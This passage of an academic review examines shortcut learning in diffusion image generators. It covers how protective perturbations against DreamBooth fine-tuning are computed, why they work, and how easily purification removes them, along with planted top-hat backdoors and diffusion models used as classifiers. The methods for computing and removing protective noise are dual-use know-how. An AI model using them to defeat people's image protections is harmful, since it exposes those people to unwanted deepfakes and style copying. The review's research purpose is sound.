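Getty chose which pictures to rely on, so these counts are not success rates and cannot show that rewording made watermarks more likely. They do show that watermarks could appear without the exact caption. Brox, the other expert, had expected rewording to make little difference because the concepts described in the text are what matter. A reworded caption about a president at a state visit still describes the sort of event Getty photographs.

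Rewording a prompt can therefore help to diagnose a link as well as break it. If a small change in wording removes the unwanted element, the model has probably tied it to particular characters in the prompt or to one caption. If the element remains, the link is more likely to involve the subject or style of the picture, and changing the training data is more likely to help, as it seems to have done for Stable Diffusion XL.

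## Noise added to protect photographs, and the shortcut it creates in fine-tuning

The planted backdoors tied ordinary words to visible things, such as a top hat. Some people want a model to tie a word to noise instead if a stranger fine-tunes it on their pictures. Personalisation lets someone use a few photographs from social media to teach a text-to-image model to draw the person in them, including in scenes that never happened. It can also teach a model to imitate an artist. A protective perturbation is a faint, computed change that the owner makes to a picture before publishing it, in the hope of spoiling any model fine-tuned on it.

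*Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains how these protections work as a case of shortcut learning. It argues that during fine-tuning the model learns to associate the word meant for the person with the added noise instead.

### DreamBooth and the identifier

The usual target is a method from *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022). It needs three to five pictures of the subject, all with the same short caption, such as "a photo of sks dog". "Dog" is the class noun, and "sks" is the identifier, a rare word that stands for this dog. The identifier has to be rare because the model would first have to unlearn the usual meaning of a common word like "special". A random string of letters works no better, since the text encoder may split it into single letters, which have their own associations. The class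 noun lets the model reuse what it has already learned about dogs, so the identifier only has to supply what makes this dog different.

Fine-tuning on so few pictures has two side effects. The model slowly forgets how to draw other dogs, and its pictures of the subject lose variety. Ruiz and colleagues therefore have the original model generate up to about 1,000 pictures of ordinary dogs and train on those too. In terms of predicted noise, the loss has two parts:

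E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² + λ · E‖ε′ − ε_θ(x′_t, t, c′)‖²

The first part covers the subject's pictures x with the caption c, and the second covers the generated pictures x′ with a caption c′ that leaves out the identifier. The number λ, usually 1, sets the balance between the two parts. About 1,000 training steps are enough, and they took five minutes on one data-centre graphics card.

This loss does not specify which feature of the pictures the identifier should stand for. If the dog wears a red collar in all four photographs, the model can lower its error by tying the collar to "sks". The star-and-moon network's training left the choice of feature open in the same way. Accidental associations like these are even more likely with only four photographs, and a protective perturbation deliberately adds another feature that the model can tie to the identifier.

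### How to compute a protective perturbation

People will only post a protected picture if it still looks right, so most methods limit the change δ to every pixel value. The limit is often written η. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, state the aim as a problem with one optimisation inside another:

maximise L(θ*, x) over δ, where θ* minimises L_DB(θ, x + δ) and |δ| ≤ η

L is the ordinary denoising loss, L_DB is DreamBooth's two-part loss, and θ* stands for the model's weights after fine-tuning on the protected pictures. A successful perturbation therefore produces a model that fits the noisy pictures but does badly on clean ones, which is very close to the definition of a shortcut.

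An exact solution would require a complete fine-tuning run for every small adjustment to the noise. Le and colleagues approximate it using a stand-in for the model that a stranger might train. They fine-tune a copy of the stand-in on clean photographs of the same person. Then they change the photographs they want to protect in small steps that raise the copy's loss, cutting back any change that exceeds the limit. Finally, they fine-tune the stand-in itself on the changed photographs and repeat the process, which they call ASPL.

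They tested the protection with Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 50 people from each of two collections of face photographs, using four protected pictures per person. On VGGFace2, a face detector found no face in 7% of the pictures from models trained on clean photographs, and in 63% of those from models trained on protected ones. Where it found a face, the average similarity to the real person fell from 0.63 to 0.33. The effect was weaker on the other collection, CelebA-HQ, where the share of pictures without a detected face rose from 10% to 31%.

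Forty people also judged sets of six pictures. The number they considered good fell from 4.72 to 0.42, but the number that showed the right person fell only from 3.70 to 1.16. People could therefore recognise the subject in some pictures they rated as bad, so the model had learned something about the face as well as the noise.

How well the protection works depends on how many of the photographs have the added noise. Le and colleagues kept the total at four and replaced protected pictures with clean ones.

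| Protected pictures | Clean pictures | No face detected | Similarity to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 | 29% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 3 | 8% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 4 | 7% | 0.63 |

We would expect this from a shortcut, because each clean picture breaks the link between the identifier and the noise. Yu and colleagues saw the same effect with invisible noise in classifiers. But the table doesn't prove that the model associates the noise with the identifier, since more clean pictures would help under almost any explanation.

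Glaze protects artists' work by shifting a picture's features towards those of another style, so that a model learns the wrong style. PhotoGuard is mainly meant to prevent people from editing a photograph with a diffusion model. *MetaCloak* (2023) protects people's photographs as ASPL does, but its noise is meant to survive changes to the picture, such as those that happen when people share it. Nightshade is a related method.

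### The identifier-noise account

According to Liu and colleagues, an ordinary portrait lies near the text "a photo of a person's face" in CLIP's vector space, and the perturbation moves it away from there, although it looks the same to us. The caption "a photo of sks person" then no longer fits the picture, because "person" does not account for what the model has to predict. The identifier "sks" has almost no meaning yet, so training can associate it with whatever the other words don't explain.

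During fine-tuning, the model can associate the identifier with either the face or the noise in the pictures. Liu and colleagues argue that the noise is easier to learn, so associating it with the identifier is the quickest way to reduce the loss. The model then produces noise when a user asks for "a photo of sks person".

First, they report, without giving figures, that random noise of the same strength does no harm, so the perturbation must do more than make the pictures grainy. Second, a fine-tuned model's pictures look much worse than the photographs it learned from, which suggests that it learned a general idea of noise instead of copying the faint pattern. The third piece of evidence comes from CLIP. In three different two-dimensional plots, the protected portraits lay well away from the "person" region, and CLIP was more likely to classify them as "noise" than before they were protected.

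For the fourth, they added a separate word for the noise to the captions during fine-tuning. The noise word then produced the noisy pattern, and the identifier produced a recognisable, clean portrait. This is the best of the four because the researchers intervened on the proposed link instead of only observing its effects. In a comparison using uncleaned photographs, the noise word raised the identity score from −0.271 to 0.160 and the quality score from −0.425 to 0.038. But the method also changed how the program sampled pictures, so the captions may not account for all of this gain.

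The protection program chose the noise because it raises the stand-in model's loss, so the noise is hard for the model at first. The model may still learn it quickly, because a large error leaves a lot to gain from learning the pattern. Among the attacks on classifiers that Yu and colleagues examined, noise designed to maximise the loss was also very easy to separate by class. However, Liu and colleagues do not measure whether the model learns the noise faster than the face, and calling the noise a "shortcut" depends on this.

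### Which words take on the noise

A result in *Anti-DreamBooth* suggests that words other than the identifier are also involved. In the usual test, the training caption was "a photo of sks person" and the caption for generated pictures of ordinary people was "a photo of person", so only "sks" distinguished the noisy pictures. Prompts with "sks" then gave distorted pictures even when the rest of the wording was new. Fine-tuning with a different identifier also preserved much of the protection, with similarity to the person at 0.30, although only 34% of pictures had no face.

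Le and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on protected photographs with the caption "a dslr portrait of sks person". When they used the same caption as the prompt, the detector found no face in 49% of the pictures. When they used "a photo of sks person" instead, that figure fell to 7%, the same as with no protection, and the face quality score was almost back to normal. But the faces were of somebody else, and their similarity to the person in the photographs was only 0.15.

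If the noise had been tied to "sks" alone, the second prompt should have produced it too. Like "sks", the words "dslr portrait" appeared only with the noisy pictures, while "a photo of" appeared with the clean, generated ones. The model seems to have tied the noise to the words that distinguished the two sets, and the identifier was only one of them. There was no matching run on unprotected photographs, so the low similarity may come partly from the change of wording. An easy and more direct test would be to fine-tune on protected photographs with a range of captions, then add or remove one word at a time in the prompts.

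Textual Inversion, another way to personalise a model, leaves the model unchanged and learns only a vector for the identifier, so anything it learns from the photographs has to be in that vector. Le and colleagues found that ASPL still worked, with similarity to the person falling from 0.50 to 0.12. An identifier can therefore hold enough of the noise to ruin the picture. DreamBooth can also change the rest of the model, so this result shows that its identifier could hold the noise too, but not that it usually does.

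### Four people and a puzzling score

Liu and colleagues compared seven protections using two scores. The identity score measures similarity to other photographs of the person, and the quality score is an automatic rating of the picture. Both scores run from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

| Protection | Model used to compute the noise | Identity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | −0.13 | 0.15 |
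| ASPL | stand-in, trained in alternation | −0.67 | −0.52 |
| E-ASPL | several stand-ins, trained in alternation | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| FSMG | stand-in, trained once on clean pictures | −0.43 | −0.54 |
| MetaCloak | several stand-ins, with altered pictures | −0.35 | −0.53 |
| Glaze | fixed | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| AdvDM | fixed | −0.27 | −0.36 |
| PhotoGuard | fixed | −0.18 | −0.24 |

All seven methods lowered both scores, and the four that involve fine-tuning a stand-in model lowered them most. That makes sense if the harm comes from what a model learns during fine-tuning, and also because the other three methods had different purposes (Glaze, for instance, is for paintings).

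These results come from only four people, with four protected photographs each. The scores are also hard to interpret. A model fine-tuned on clean photographs should draw the right person fairly well, but its identity score was −0.13.

With ASPL, the full repair method raised identity to 0.09 and quality to 0.62, both better than ordinary training on the original, clean photographs (−0.13 and 0.15). A repaired copy of a photograph can't contain more information about a face than the original does. When Liu and colleagues applied the same method to the clean photographs, those scores also rose, to 0.14 and 0.54. By that comparison, about a third of the improvement under ASPL has nothing to do with the noise. Photographs protected with MetaCloak had a higher identity score after repair (0.38) than clean ones did after the same repair (0.14), which is more likely to be chance or a fault in the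 score than a real benefit of protection.

The result for the noise word also depends heavily on the phrase used. Liu and colleagues tried four phrases built in much the same way, and the average of the two scores was 0.344 for the best, −0.130 and −0.163 for the next two, and −0.610 for the worst. In a separate comparison, training with no repair averaged −0.348, so the worst phrase may have been worse than doing nothing. The researchers suggest that rare or abstract words isolate the noise better, but four phrases are too few to establish that. The experiment shows that a separate word can absorb the noise, but not that one usually will.

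The protections still worked in these tests, and *Anti-DreamBooth* supports that finding with far more people. It is less certain whether the shortcut explains the damage, and if so, how much of it.

### The image encoder

Stable Diffusion's denoiser works on latent codes instead of pixels. A separate encoder produces the code for each picture, and a decoder turns the denoised code back into a picture. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) argue that protective noise works mainly by making this encoder produce the wrong code.

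They found that the change to the latent code could be about ten times as large as the change to the pixels, once both were on a common scale. They also passed protected pictures through the encoder and decoder without using the denoiser, and saw much the same blurring and false patterns as in the edited pictures. Finally, they applied a perturbation directly to the latent code, with a limit nearly ten times as high as the one for pixels. The denoiser's predictions were still reasonable, possibly because it trains on inputs full of random noise.

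Results from models without an image encoder give further support. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) computed perturbations for six diffusion models and measured how much they degraded the models' edits of the pictures. At the largest limit, 16 of 255 brightness levels, FID rose by 89 to 181 points for the three models with an encoder, with Stable Diffusion 1.5 rising the most, from 45 to 226. FID rose by one or two points for the three models that work directly on pixels.

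Neither of these two studies tested DreamBooth, although Xue and colleagues did include Textual Inversion. In editing, the model stays fixed and the noise only has to disturb one picture, whereas fine-tuning gives the model about a thousand steps to learn the noise. A denoiser that resists the noise during editing could still learn it during fine-tuning.

In *CAT*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested nine protections and found that the latent codes of protected pictures lay further from the originals' codes than did those of pictures with random noise of the same maximum size. This fits Liu and colleagues' report that random noise is harmless, and gives a reason for it that does not involve the identifier. Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on a single picture until it had memorised it, and compared what it generated with the code it had been trained on. The model reproduced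 distorted codes about as accurately as clean ones, both with DreamBooth and with LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small set of added weights. They conclude that the denoiser learns faithfully from protected pictures, but the encoder has already distorted the codes it learns from.

Liu and colleagues observed that random noise does less harm than the perturbation, and that the decoded pictures look worse than the photographs. Both observations fit this explanation as well as they fit theirs, since both should occur if the encoder turns a faint change into a large one. Their CLIP plots are also indirect evidence. Stable Diffusion uses only CLIP's text encoder, so the denoiser never receives a photograph's CLIP vector during fine-tuning. A portrait's move towards "noise" in CLIP's space may show that the perturbation disturbs image networks in general, but it cannot itself cause the model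 to mislearn the caption.

The encoder is only part of the explanation. The photographs with the noise word went through the same encoder, and the identifier still produced clean portraits. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, Glaze and PhotoGuard, which mainly target the encoder, also did less damage than the methods that train a stand-in model.

The two explanations are mostly compatible because they concern different stages. The encoder amplifies a faint perturbation enough to matter, and fine-tuning then ties the resulting pattern to whichever words accompany it. But the explanations differ on whether the model learns the face. Liu and colleagues describe the model as learning the noise instead of the person, while Peng and colleagues' result suggests that it learns both, since it reproduces the whole distorted code. The user study in *Anti-DreamBooth* supports the second view, because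 people still recognised the subject in some of the spoiled pictures. The effect of the noise word also supports it, because the word could restore the portrait only if the model had been able to learn the face from the protected photographs.

Settling this would require comparing, for the same people, how well the model learned the face and the noise at each stage of fine-tuning. *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (2026) still treats the separate effects on the encoder and the denoiser as its core research question.

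### The text encoder

Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?*, blame a different component, the text encoder. DreamBooth can fine-tune it along with the denoiser or leave it unchanged. The researchers compared the weights of models trained on clean and on protected photographs, and concluded that training the text encoder made a large difference to the protection. The generated pictures were also worse when both components were trained than when only the denoiser was.

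Their most extreme case is Textual Inversion, which produced almost illegible pictures when trained with Anti-DreamBooth's noise, and its FID rose from 136 to 501. They class this method as training the text encoder, but it changes only the new word's vector, so the result is at least as good evidence about the identifier as about the encoder.

A larger change in the text encoder's weights also doesn't show that the problem starts there. The encoder may change because it is a convenient place to store a new link between a word and a pattern. If so, Zhao and colleagues' finding is more a part of the identifier-noise account than an alternative to it. Liu and colleagues consider the finding too narrow, but their experiments trained the text encoder and the denoiser together, so they cannot separate the effects of the two. Repeating the noise-word test with the text encoder fixed would show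 whether the link can form in the denoiser alone.

### How long the protection lasts

Protective noise has to work on a model that the person using it has never seen. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) lists three requirements for this: the noise must hardly alter how the picture looks, strongly affect what a model learns, and survive both ordinary processing and deliberate attempts to remove it.

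The first two requirements conflict. Le and colleagues varied the limit η and found that the smallest value they tried, 0.01, had almost no effect, with no face detected in 8% of pictures compared with 7% for unprotected photographs. At 0.15 the figure was 80%, but the photographs were visibly degraded, according to a standard measure of perceived difference. They used 0.05 by default.

The third has proved harder. *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation* (2024), a survey, finds that existing methods do not hold up well even against common changes to a picture. Zhao and colleagues reached the same conclusion about the two protections they studied most closely, and warn that such tools could give people a false sense of security. How well a protection works also depends on the fine-tuning method. In their tests, one protection spoiled the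 pictures produced with Textual Inversion but left those produced with LoRA about as good as pictures from clean training.

Researchers have also deliberately removed protections before fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues cite several studies that did this, including one by Hönig and colleagues, but their own method weakened the protections by adapting the model instead. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes existing protections as "vulnerable and largely ineffective" once someone cleans the pictures, and proposes more resistant noise. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) also assumes from the outset that an attacker may clean the pictures. Newer protections may last longer, but so far researchers have designed each one in response to a removal method that already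 existed.

The identifier-noise account gives one reason to expect that the protection can be undone. If the model fails because it has learned the noise alongside the face, the face is still in the photograph, and any method that separates the two will recover it. A perturbation that destroyed the information would be much harder to undo, but it would also damage the picture for people viewing it, which the limit on δ is meant to prevent.

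Glaze and similar tools may discourage casual imitation of an artist's style, but they can't guarantee that the style is safe. An artist has to choose a protection when publishing a picture, while somebody who saves a copy can wait for a better way to remove the protection. Updating it later doesn't change the copies that others already have.

Photographs that are already public can also undermine this protection. In Le and colleagues' test, three clean photographs among four made the protection almost useless, and many people have more than three online. People may also worry about editing, which needs only one photograph and no fine-tuning. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) found that a perturbation can make the edited picture follow the prompt more closely, so it may sometimes help the person it was meant to stop.

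## Diffusion models used as classifiers: evidence that generative training resists some shortcuts

Tests that use diffusion models to label images provide the main evidence that these models don't learn the same shortcuts as ordinary classifiers, although their failures at generating images might suggest that they do.

### From denoising error to a label

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2023) showed that a diffusion model can classify pictures without further training. A program adds noise to a picture and chooses the label under which the denoiser predicts that noise best, as in Gaudi and colleagues' test with coloured digits.

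The justification starts from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a label c for a picture x:

p(c | x) = p(c) · p(x | c) / Σ p(c′) · p(x | c′), summed over the labels c′

If all labels are equally likely in advance, the best one is the label with the highest p(x | c). A diffusion model cannot calculate this probability directly, because it would have to add up every sequence of noisy pictures that could lead to x. But its training is based on a lower bound. Leaving out one small term, this is:

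log p(x | c) ≥ C − E[Σ w_t · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²], summed over the steps t

C is the same for every label, so the label with the smallest weighted error has the highest bound. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues set all the weights w_t to 1, as training usually does, and treat the result as if it were log p(x | c):

p(c | x) ≈ exp(−error for c) / Σ exp(−error for c′)

The label with the highest bound may not have the highest probability, and with equal weights the formula is no longer strictly a bound. But a diffusion model trained on ImageNet labelled more of the test pictures correctly with equal weights (77.5%) than with the exact weights (71.6%).

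Suppose that a picture shows a duck on a lawn and the candidate labels are "duck" and "chicken". With invented errors for three random noises, the calculation looks like this:

| Noise | Error under "duck" | Error under "chicken" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 32.6 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 1.0 |
| Average | 21.0 | 22.0 | 1.0 |

The method chooses "duck", with a probability of e⁻²¹ / (e⁻²¹ + e⁻²²), or about 73%. It uses the same noises for every label because the errors vary much more between noises than between labels. A program that tested "duck" only with noise 2 and "chicken" only with noise 1 would choose "chicken". The method is also slow, taking Stable Diffusion about 1,000 seconds to label one picture when there were 1,000 candidate labels.

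An early sign of robustness came from ImageNet-A, a set of pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. The best diffusion classifier trained on ImageNet got 30.2% of them right and the best ordinary classifier in the comparison got 20.8%, although the ordinary one was slightly better on standard ImageNet. The diffusion classifier had no such advantage on two other altered test sets. ImageNet-A may also be easier for any model whose mistakes differ from a ResNet-50's.

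### Generative classifiers trained on biased data

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested known spurious correlations more directly. They trained diffusion models from scratch on four image datasets, and a language model that predicts one token at a time on a dataset of online comments. For comparison, they trained ordinary classifiers in the standard way and with three methods meant to reduce reliance on spurious features. None of the methods received information about which feature was spurious.

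| Dataset | Harder test | Standard, usual test | Standard, harder test | Best ordinary method, harder test | Generative, usual test | Generative, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | worst group | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | worst group | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | new hospital | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
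| FMoW (satellite images) | later years, worst region | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (text) | worst group | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did best on all five of the harder tests. Their lead on CelebA was only half a point, however, and on the comments the generative classifier did better on its worst group but lost almost 11 points on the usual test. The results for Waterbirds and the tissue slides are much more convincing.

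Even on Waterbirds, the diffusion models' 79.4% is below the 91.4% that Group DRO reached, though Group DRO used group labels and a network pretrained on ImageNet. The diffusion models also relied on outside data, since they worked on latent codes from an encoder trained on other pictures. When Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced that encoder with a simple one fitted to each dataset, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 61.7%, still nearly twice the figure for standard training.

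### Why modelling the whole picture may help

An ordinary classifier can stop learning about birds once it can label most pictures confidently from the background, because those pictures then contribute almost nothing to its loss. A generative classifier has to predict the whole picture, so it still has to learn what the bird looks like.

Li, Kumar and Pathak checked this by measuring how strongly each example pushed the model's weights to change during training on the comments. For the ordinary classifier, the push from examples that fitted the spurious correlation soon vanished. For the generative one, the push stayed about the same for examples that fitted the correlation and examples that didn't. This fits the explanation but is not strong evidence for it, because a generative model can always make an example a little more probable, even when it has nothing useful left to learn.

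Larger ordinary networks did no better on Waterbirds, so model size doesn't explain the generative classifiers' advantage. On the comments, a model trained to predict both the text and its label had a worst-group accuracy of 35.4%, about the same as one trained to predict the label alone (35.7%). Training a model to predict the text from the label raised this to 61.4%. The model therefore has to learn how the input depends on the label, not just model the input.

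Modelling every feature doesn't mean relying on them equally. Li, Kumar and Pathak studied this with artificial data and linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a simple generative classifier that fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class. If the features vary independently within each class, LDA gives each feature a weight proportional to

(difference between the class averages) / (variance within a class)

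In their data, the intended feature is close to +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of σ. The spurious feature matches the class in 90% of examples and has the opposite value in the rest. If the spurious feature is also +1 or −1, the formula gives the weights below. The last row uses 99.9% instead of 90%.

| Spurious feature matches the class | σ of the intended feature | Spurious weight ÷ intended weight |
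|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 99.9% | 0.15 | 5.6 |

The experiments match the first two rows. At σ = 0.15, LDA gave the spurious feature almost no weight after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression, an ordinary classifier, needed thousands. At σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both the usual and the minority examples. A generative classifier therefore relies most on whichever feature is most consistent within a class. This helps when the shape of a duck is more consistent than its background, but it would hurt with a watermark that looks the same in every picture.

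### The preference for shape

Generative models also differ from most classifiers when shape and texture conflict. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested three text-to-image models on the earlier pictures with mixed shapes and textures, such as the cat with an elephant's skin. On the same measure, the diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion classified the pictures by shape 99% and 93% of the time, and Parti, which does not use diffusion, did so 92% of the time. The figure was 96% for people and 21% for a standard ResNet-50.

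Part of this preference probably comes from the noise, which hides fine texture before it hides outlines and so encourages a network to rely on shape. When Jaini and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, on pictures with diffusion-style noise, its shape-bias score rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the test pictures were noisy too. But noise can't explain Parti's score, and the three generators also had far more training data than the ResNet-50.

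Later work has made the result harder to interpret. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) kept the network design and data the same but varied how much the network learned to model images and to label them. Its preference for shape was most like people's when training combined the two aims, rather than when it was purely generative. The study used energy-based models, so this finding may not apply to diffusion models.

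*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that people agreed only weakly about which textures the test pictures showed (0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.73 for shapes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) notes that a model can also score highly by suppressing texture without representing shape any better. Stable Diffusion's 93% is therefore good evidence that it does not favour texture in this test, but weaker evidence that it sees shapes as people do.

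### A large diffusion model that relies on backgrounds

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest counter-example. It compares Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 2 also uses, on pictures from 20 ImageNet classes with altered backgrounds.

| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
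| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Regenerated to suit the object's class | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Altered colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell by 15 points with altered colours and 19 with altered textures. The paper reports that OpenCLIP lost about 2 points, but its table shows losses of 5.5 and 7.4, so the gap between the models is smaller than claimed, though still large. Stable Diffusion also lost 10 points when the background was missing. This may be partly because such pictures differ from its training data, which would lower its accuracy even if it did not use the background as a clue.

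Fathi and colleagues attribute the problem to summing the error over the whole picture. In the duck example, suppose the bird accounts for 6 of the 21 points of error under "duck" and 9 of the 22 under "chicken", and the lawn accounts for the other 15 and 13. "Duck" has the lower total because the bird favors it by 3 points, while the lawn favors "chicken" by only 2. If the lawn covered twice the area, the totals would be 36 and 35, and "chicken" would win.

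They consider this flaw inherent in the scoring rule, but it also depends on the denoiser's mistakes. A perfect denoiser could predict most of a large lawn from the parts still visible through the noise, whatever the label, so doubling the lawn's area would make little difference.

Stable Diffusion did better than OpenCLIP on a different shortcut. The researchers showed each model two fruits or vegetables and tested which colour it assigned to one of them. With natural colours, Stable Diffusion chose the other object's colour 64% of the time, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP. With unnatural colours, the figures fell to 34% and 36%. Both models seem to have relied on the objects' usual colours, but Stable Diffusion relied on them less.

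These results are compatible with the ones from Waterbirds because the comparisons were different. The Waterbirds test compared a diffusion model with networks trained on the same few thousand pictures, which included both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. The test here used a strong web-trained model for comparison, and backgrounds that neither model may have seen before. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) also found that CLIP models usually beat three versions of Stable Diffusion at matching real pictures to captions, except in tests of spatial position. Generative training seems to make models rely less on some spurious correlations, but it does not make them generally more robust than the best alternatives.

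### Recognising a rare combination and drawing it

A diffusion model can recognise a waterbird in a forest, yet image generators asked for iced coke in a tea cup put it in a glass. One possible reason is that recognising an unusual combination is easier than generating it. To label a duck on a lawn correctly, a model only has to assign the picture a higher probability under "duck" than under "chicken", and both probabilities can be tiny.

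Li, Kumar and Pathak show how far apart the two abilities can be. Take any model p(x | c) that classifies well and mix it with a distribution of unrelated pictures, q(x):

λ · p(x | c) + (1 − λ) · q(x)

The second term is the same for every label, so with equally likely labels the mixture classifies exactly as well as before. But if λ is close to 0, nearly all of its samples come from q. Their CelebA model showed some of this gap between classification and generation early in training, when it reached 90% accuracy but its portraits still had obvious flaws.

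The mixture proves that a model could recognise what it cannot draw, but it doesn't prove that this explains override failures. Jeong and colleagues came closest to testing that explanation, by using the same models for both tasks. Three versions of Stable Diffusion drew pictures from short prompts, and people picked out the correct ones. Each version then had to match its own correct pictures to their prompts. Across versions and types of prompt, drawing accuracy and recognition accuracy were positively correlated (0.77). Recognition accuracy fell sharply on pictures drawn by the other versions, by up to 40% for Stable Diffusion 3. That version drew best of the three, but it recognised real pictures less accurately than the older ones did (39% against 43%).

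This shows that the two abilities are related but can diverge when the style of picture changes. It leaves open whether a model can recognise the combinations it fails to draw, since each model's own set contained only its successes. A direct test would be to give Qwen-Image photographs of women movers and see whether "a woman mover" produces a lower error than "a man mover". Some failures affect both tasks. Jaini and colleagues found that their models struggled both to recognise rotated objects and to draw them.

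A model can also represent two features separately and still reproduce their correlation, so it could recognise every duck on a lawn but rarely draw a duck there unless the prompt asks for it. Gaudi and colleagues' tests with coloured digits provide an example of this in image generation. This explains what a model draws by default, but not its failures to follow prompts that contradict the correlation.

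For override failures, the amount of noise may matter more. A classifier usually averages its errors over all noise levels, including light noise that leaves the duck visible. A generator settles the layout under heavy noise and normally uses guidance, unlike the classifier. Fathi and colleagues found some support for this in the colour test. Under heavy noise, from about step 600 of 1,000 upwards, the error was mostly on the wrong object when the colours were natural and mostly on the right object when they were unnatural.

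In the same study, Stable Diffusion redrew a noisy picture of a table and a round clock with the prompt "a square table and another object". Square shapes appeared on the clock, while the table hardly changed. Without the word "square" in the prompt, the clock stayed as it was. This connects a mistake in recognition to one in drawing, but it is a single illustration, and nobody has yet compared the two across many prompts in the same model.

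Resistance to misleading backgrounds is also weak evidence of resistance to planted noise. A lake varies from picture to picture and sometimes appears with the wrong bird, whereas an attacker can add almost the same pattern to every picture of a class. Under the LDA formula, a feature that varies so little should get a very large weight. None of these studies trained a generative classifier on pictures with planted noise. Researchers could easily test this with Yu and colleagues' synthetic patterns by training a diffusion model on the altered CIFAR-10 pictures, using it to label clean ones, and checking whether its accuracy drops to near chance, as the ResNet-18's did.

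## Why shortcuts in image generators have been little studied

The claim that shortcuts in image generators are understudied is only partly right. Research on shortcut learning rarely covers image generators, but a good deal of the work on these models deals with shortcuts under other names.

### How much shortcut research covers generators

In December 2024, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* listed generative models among the field's open challenges. Of the 29 entries in its table of datasets with known spurious correlations, 26 are for classification and one, the Implicit Concept Dataset, is for image generation. That dataset systematically pairs QR codes, watermarks and patches of text with certain outputs. The survey also points out that most existing remedies change the training data or the training process, which is hard to do with a large model that somebody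 else has already trained.

The *Workshop on Spurious Correlation and Shortcut Learning* at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, shows a similar imbalance. Asadollahzadeh, Ghaznavi and colleagues organised the workshop, and its programme lists 55 papers. Judging by their titles, only one, the workshop version of CoInD, is about spurious correlations in an image generator. Gaudi and colleagues begin that paper by stating that generative models "are not immune to spurious correlations", which hardly anyone would have needed to say about classifiers by 2025.

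At least two other papers at the workshop used diffusion models as tools. According to one of their abstracts, in the ICLR 2025 SCSL Workshop's *Accepted Papers* (2025), a diffusion model trained on correlated features can generate new combinations of them at certain stages of training. This finding concerns shortcuts in image generators, but the researchers used it to make classifiers more robust.

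Liu and colleagues sometimes provide weaker evidence than they seem to that shortcuts in image generators have been little studied. They use the word "under-explored" for the narrower question of how to restore the correct causal links when someone fine-tunes a model on perturbed photographs. They also claim to give the first mechanistic explanation of why protective perturbations work against fine-tuning, and name only one earlier attempt. The counts are better evidence than such statements, because researchers have a reason to describe the area around their own work as little studied.

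The counts are also limited because a workshop on shortcut learning receives papers from people who use that term. Someone who studies gender in pictures of engineers would probably submit to a fairness conference instead.

### The same problem under other names

The survey argues that research on shortcuts has developed separately under different terms, and that researchers therefore rarely compare their methods with relevant ones from elsewhere. Work on image generators usually uses the terms bias, misalignment, object omission, memorisation and poisoning. Researchers in these areas have studied many symptoms of shortcuts, but they tend to measure different parts of the problem.

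| Usual name | Case | Link in the training data | Result when the prompt states the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | Engineers and other occupations, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Counted in LAION | Right gender for 98% of gendered training captions |
| Social bias | Movers and other subjects, Qwen-Image | Not counted | Often the stereotype instead |
| Misalignment | Iced coke in a tea cup, SDXL | Assumed | Often a glass instead |
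| Compositionality | Coloured digits, small models | Set by the researchers | Often wrong for unseen combinations |
| Poisoning | Einstein in a top hat, Stable Diffusion | Planted by the researchers | Not tested |

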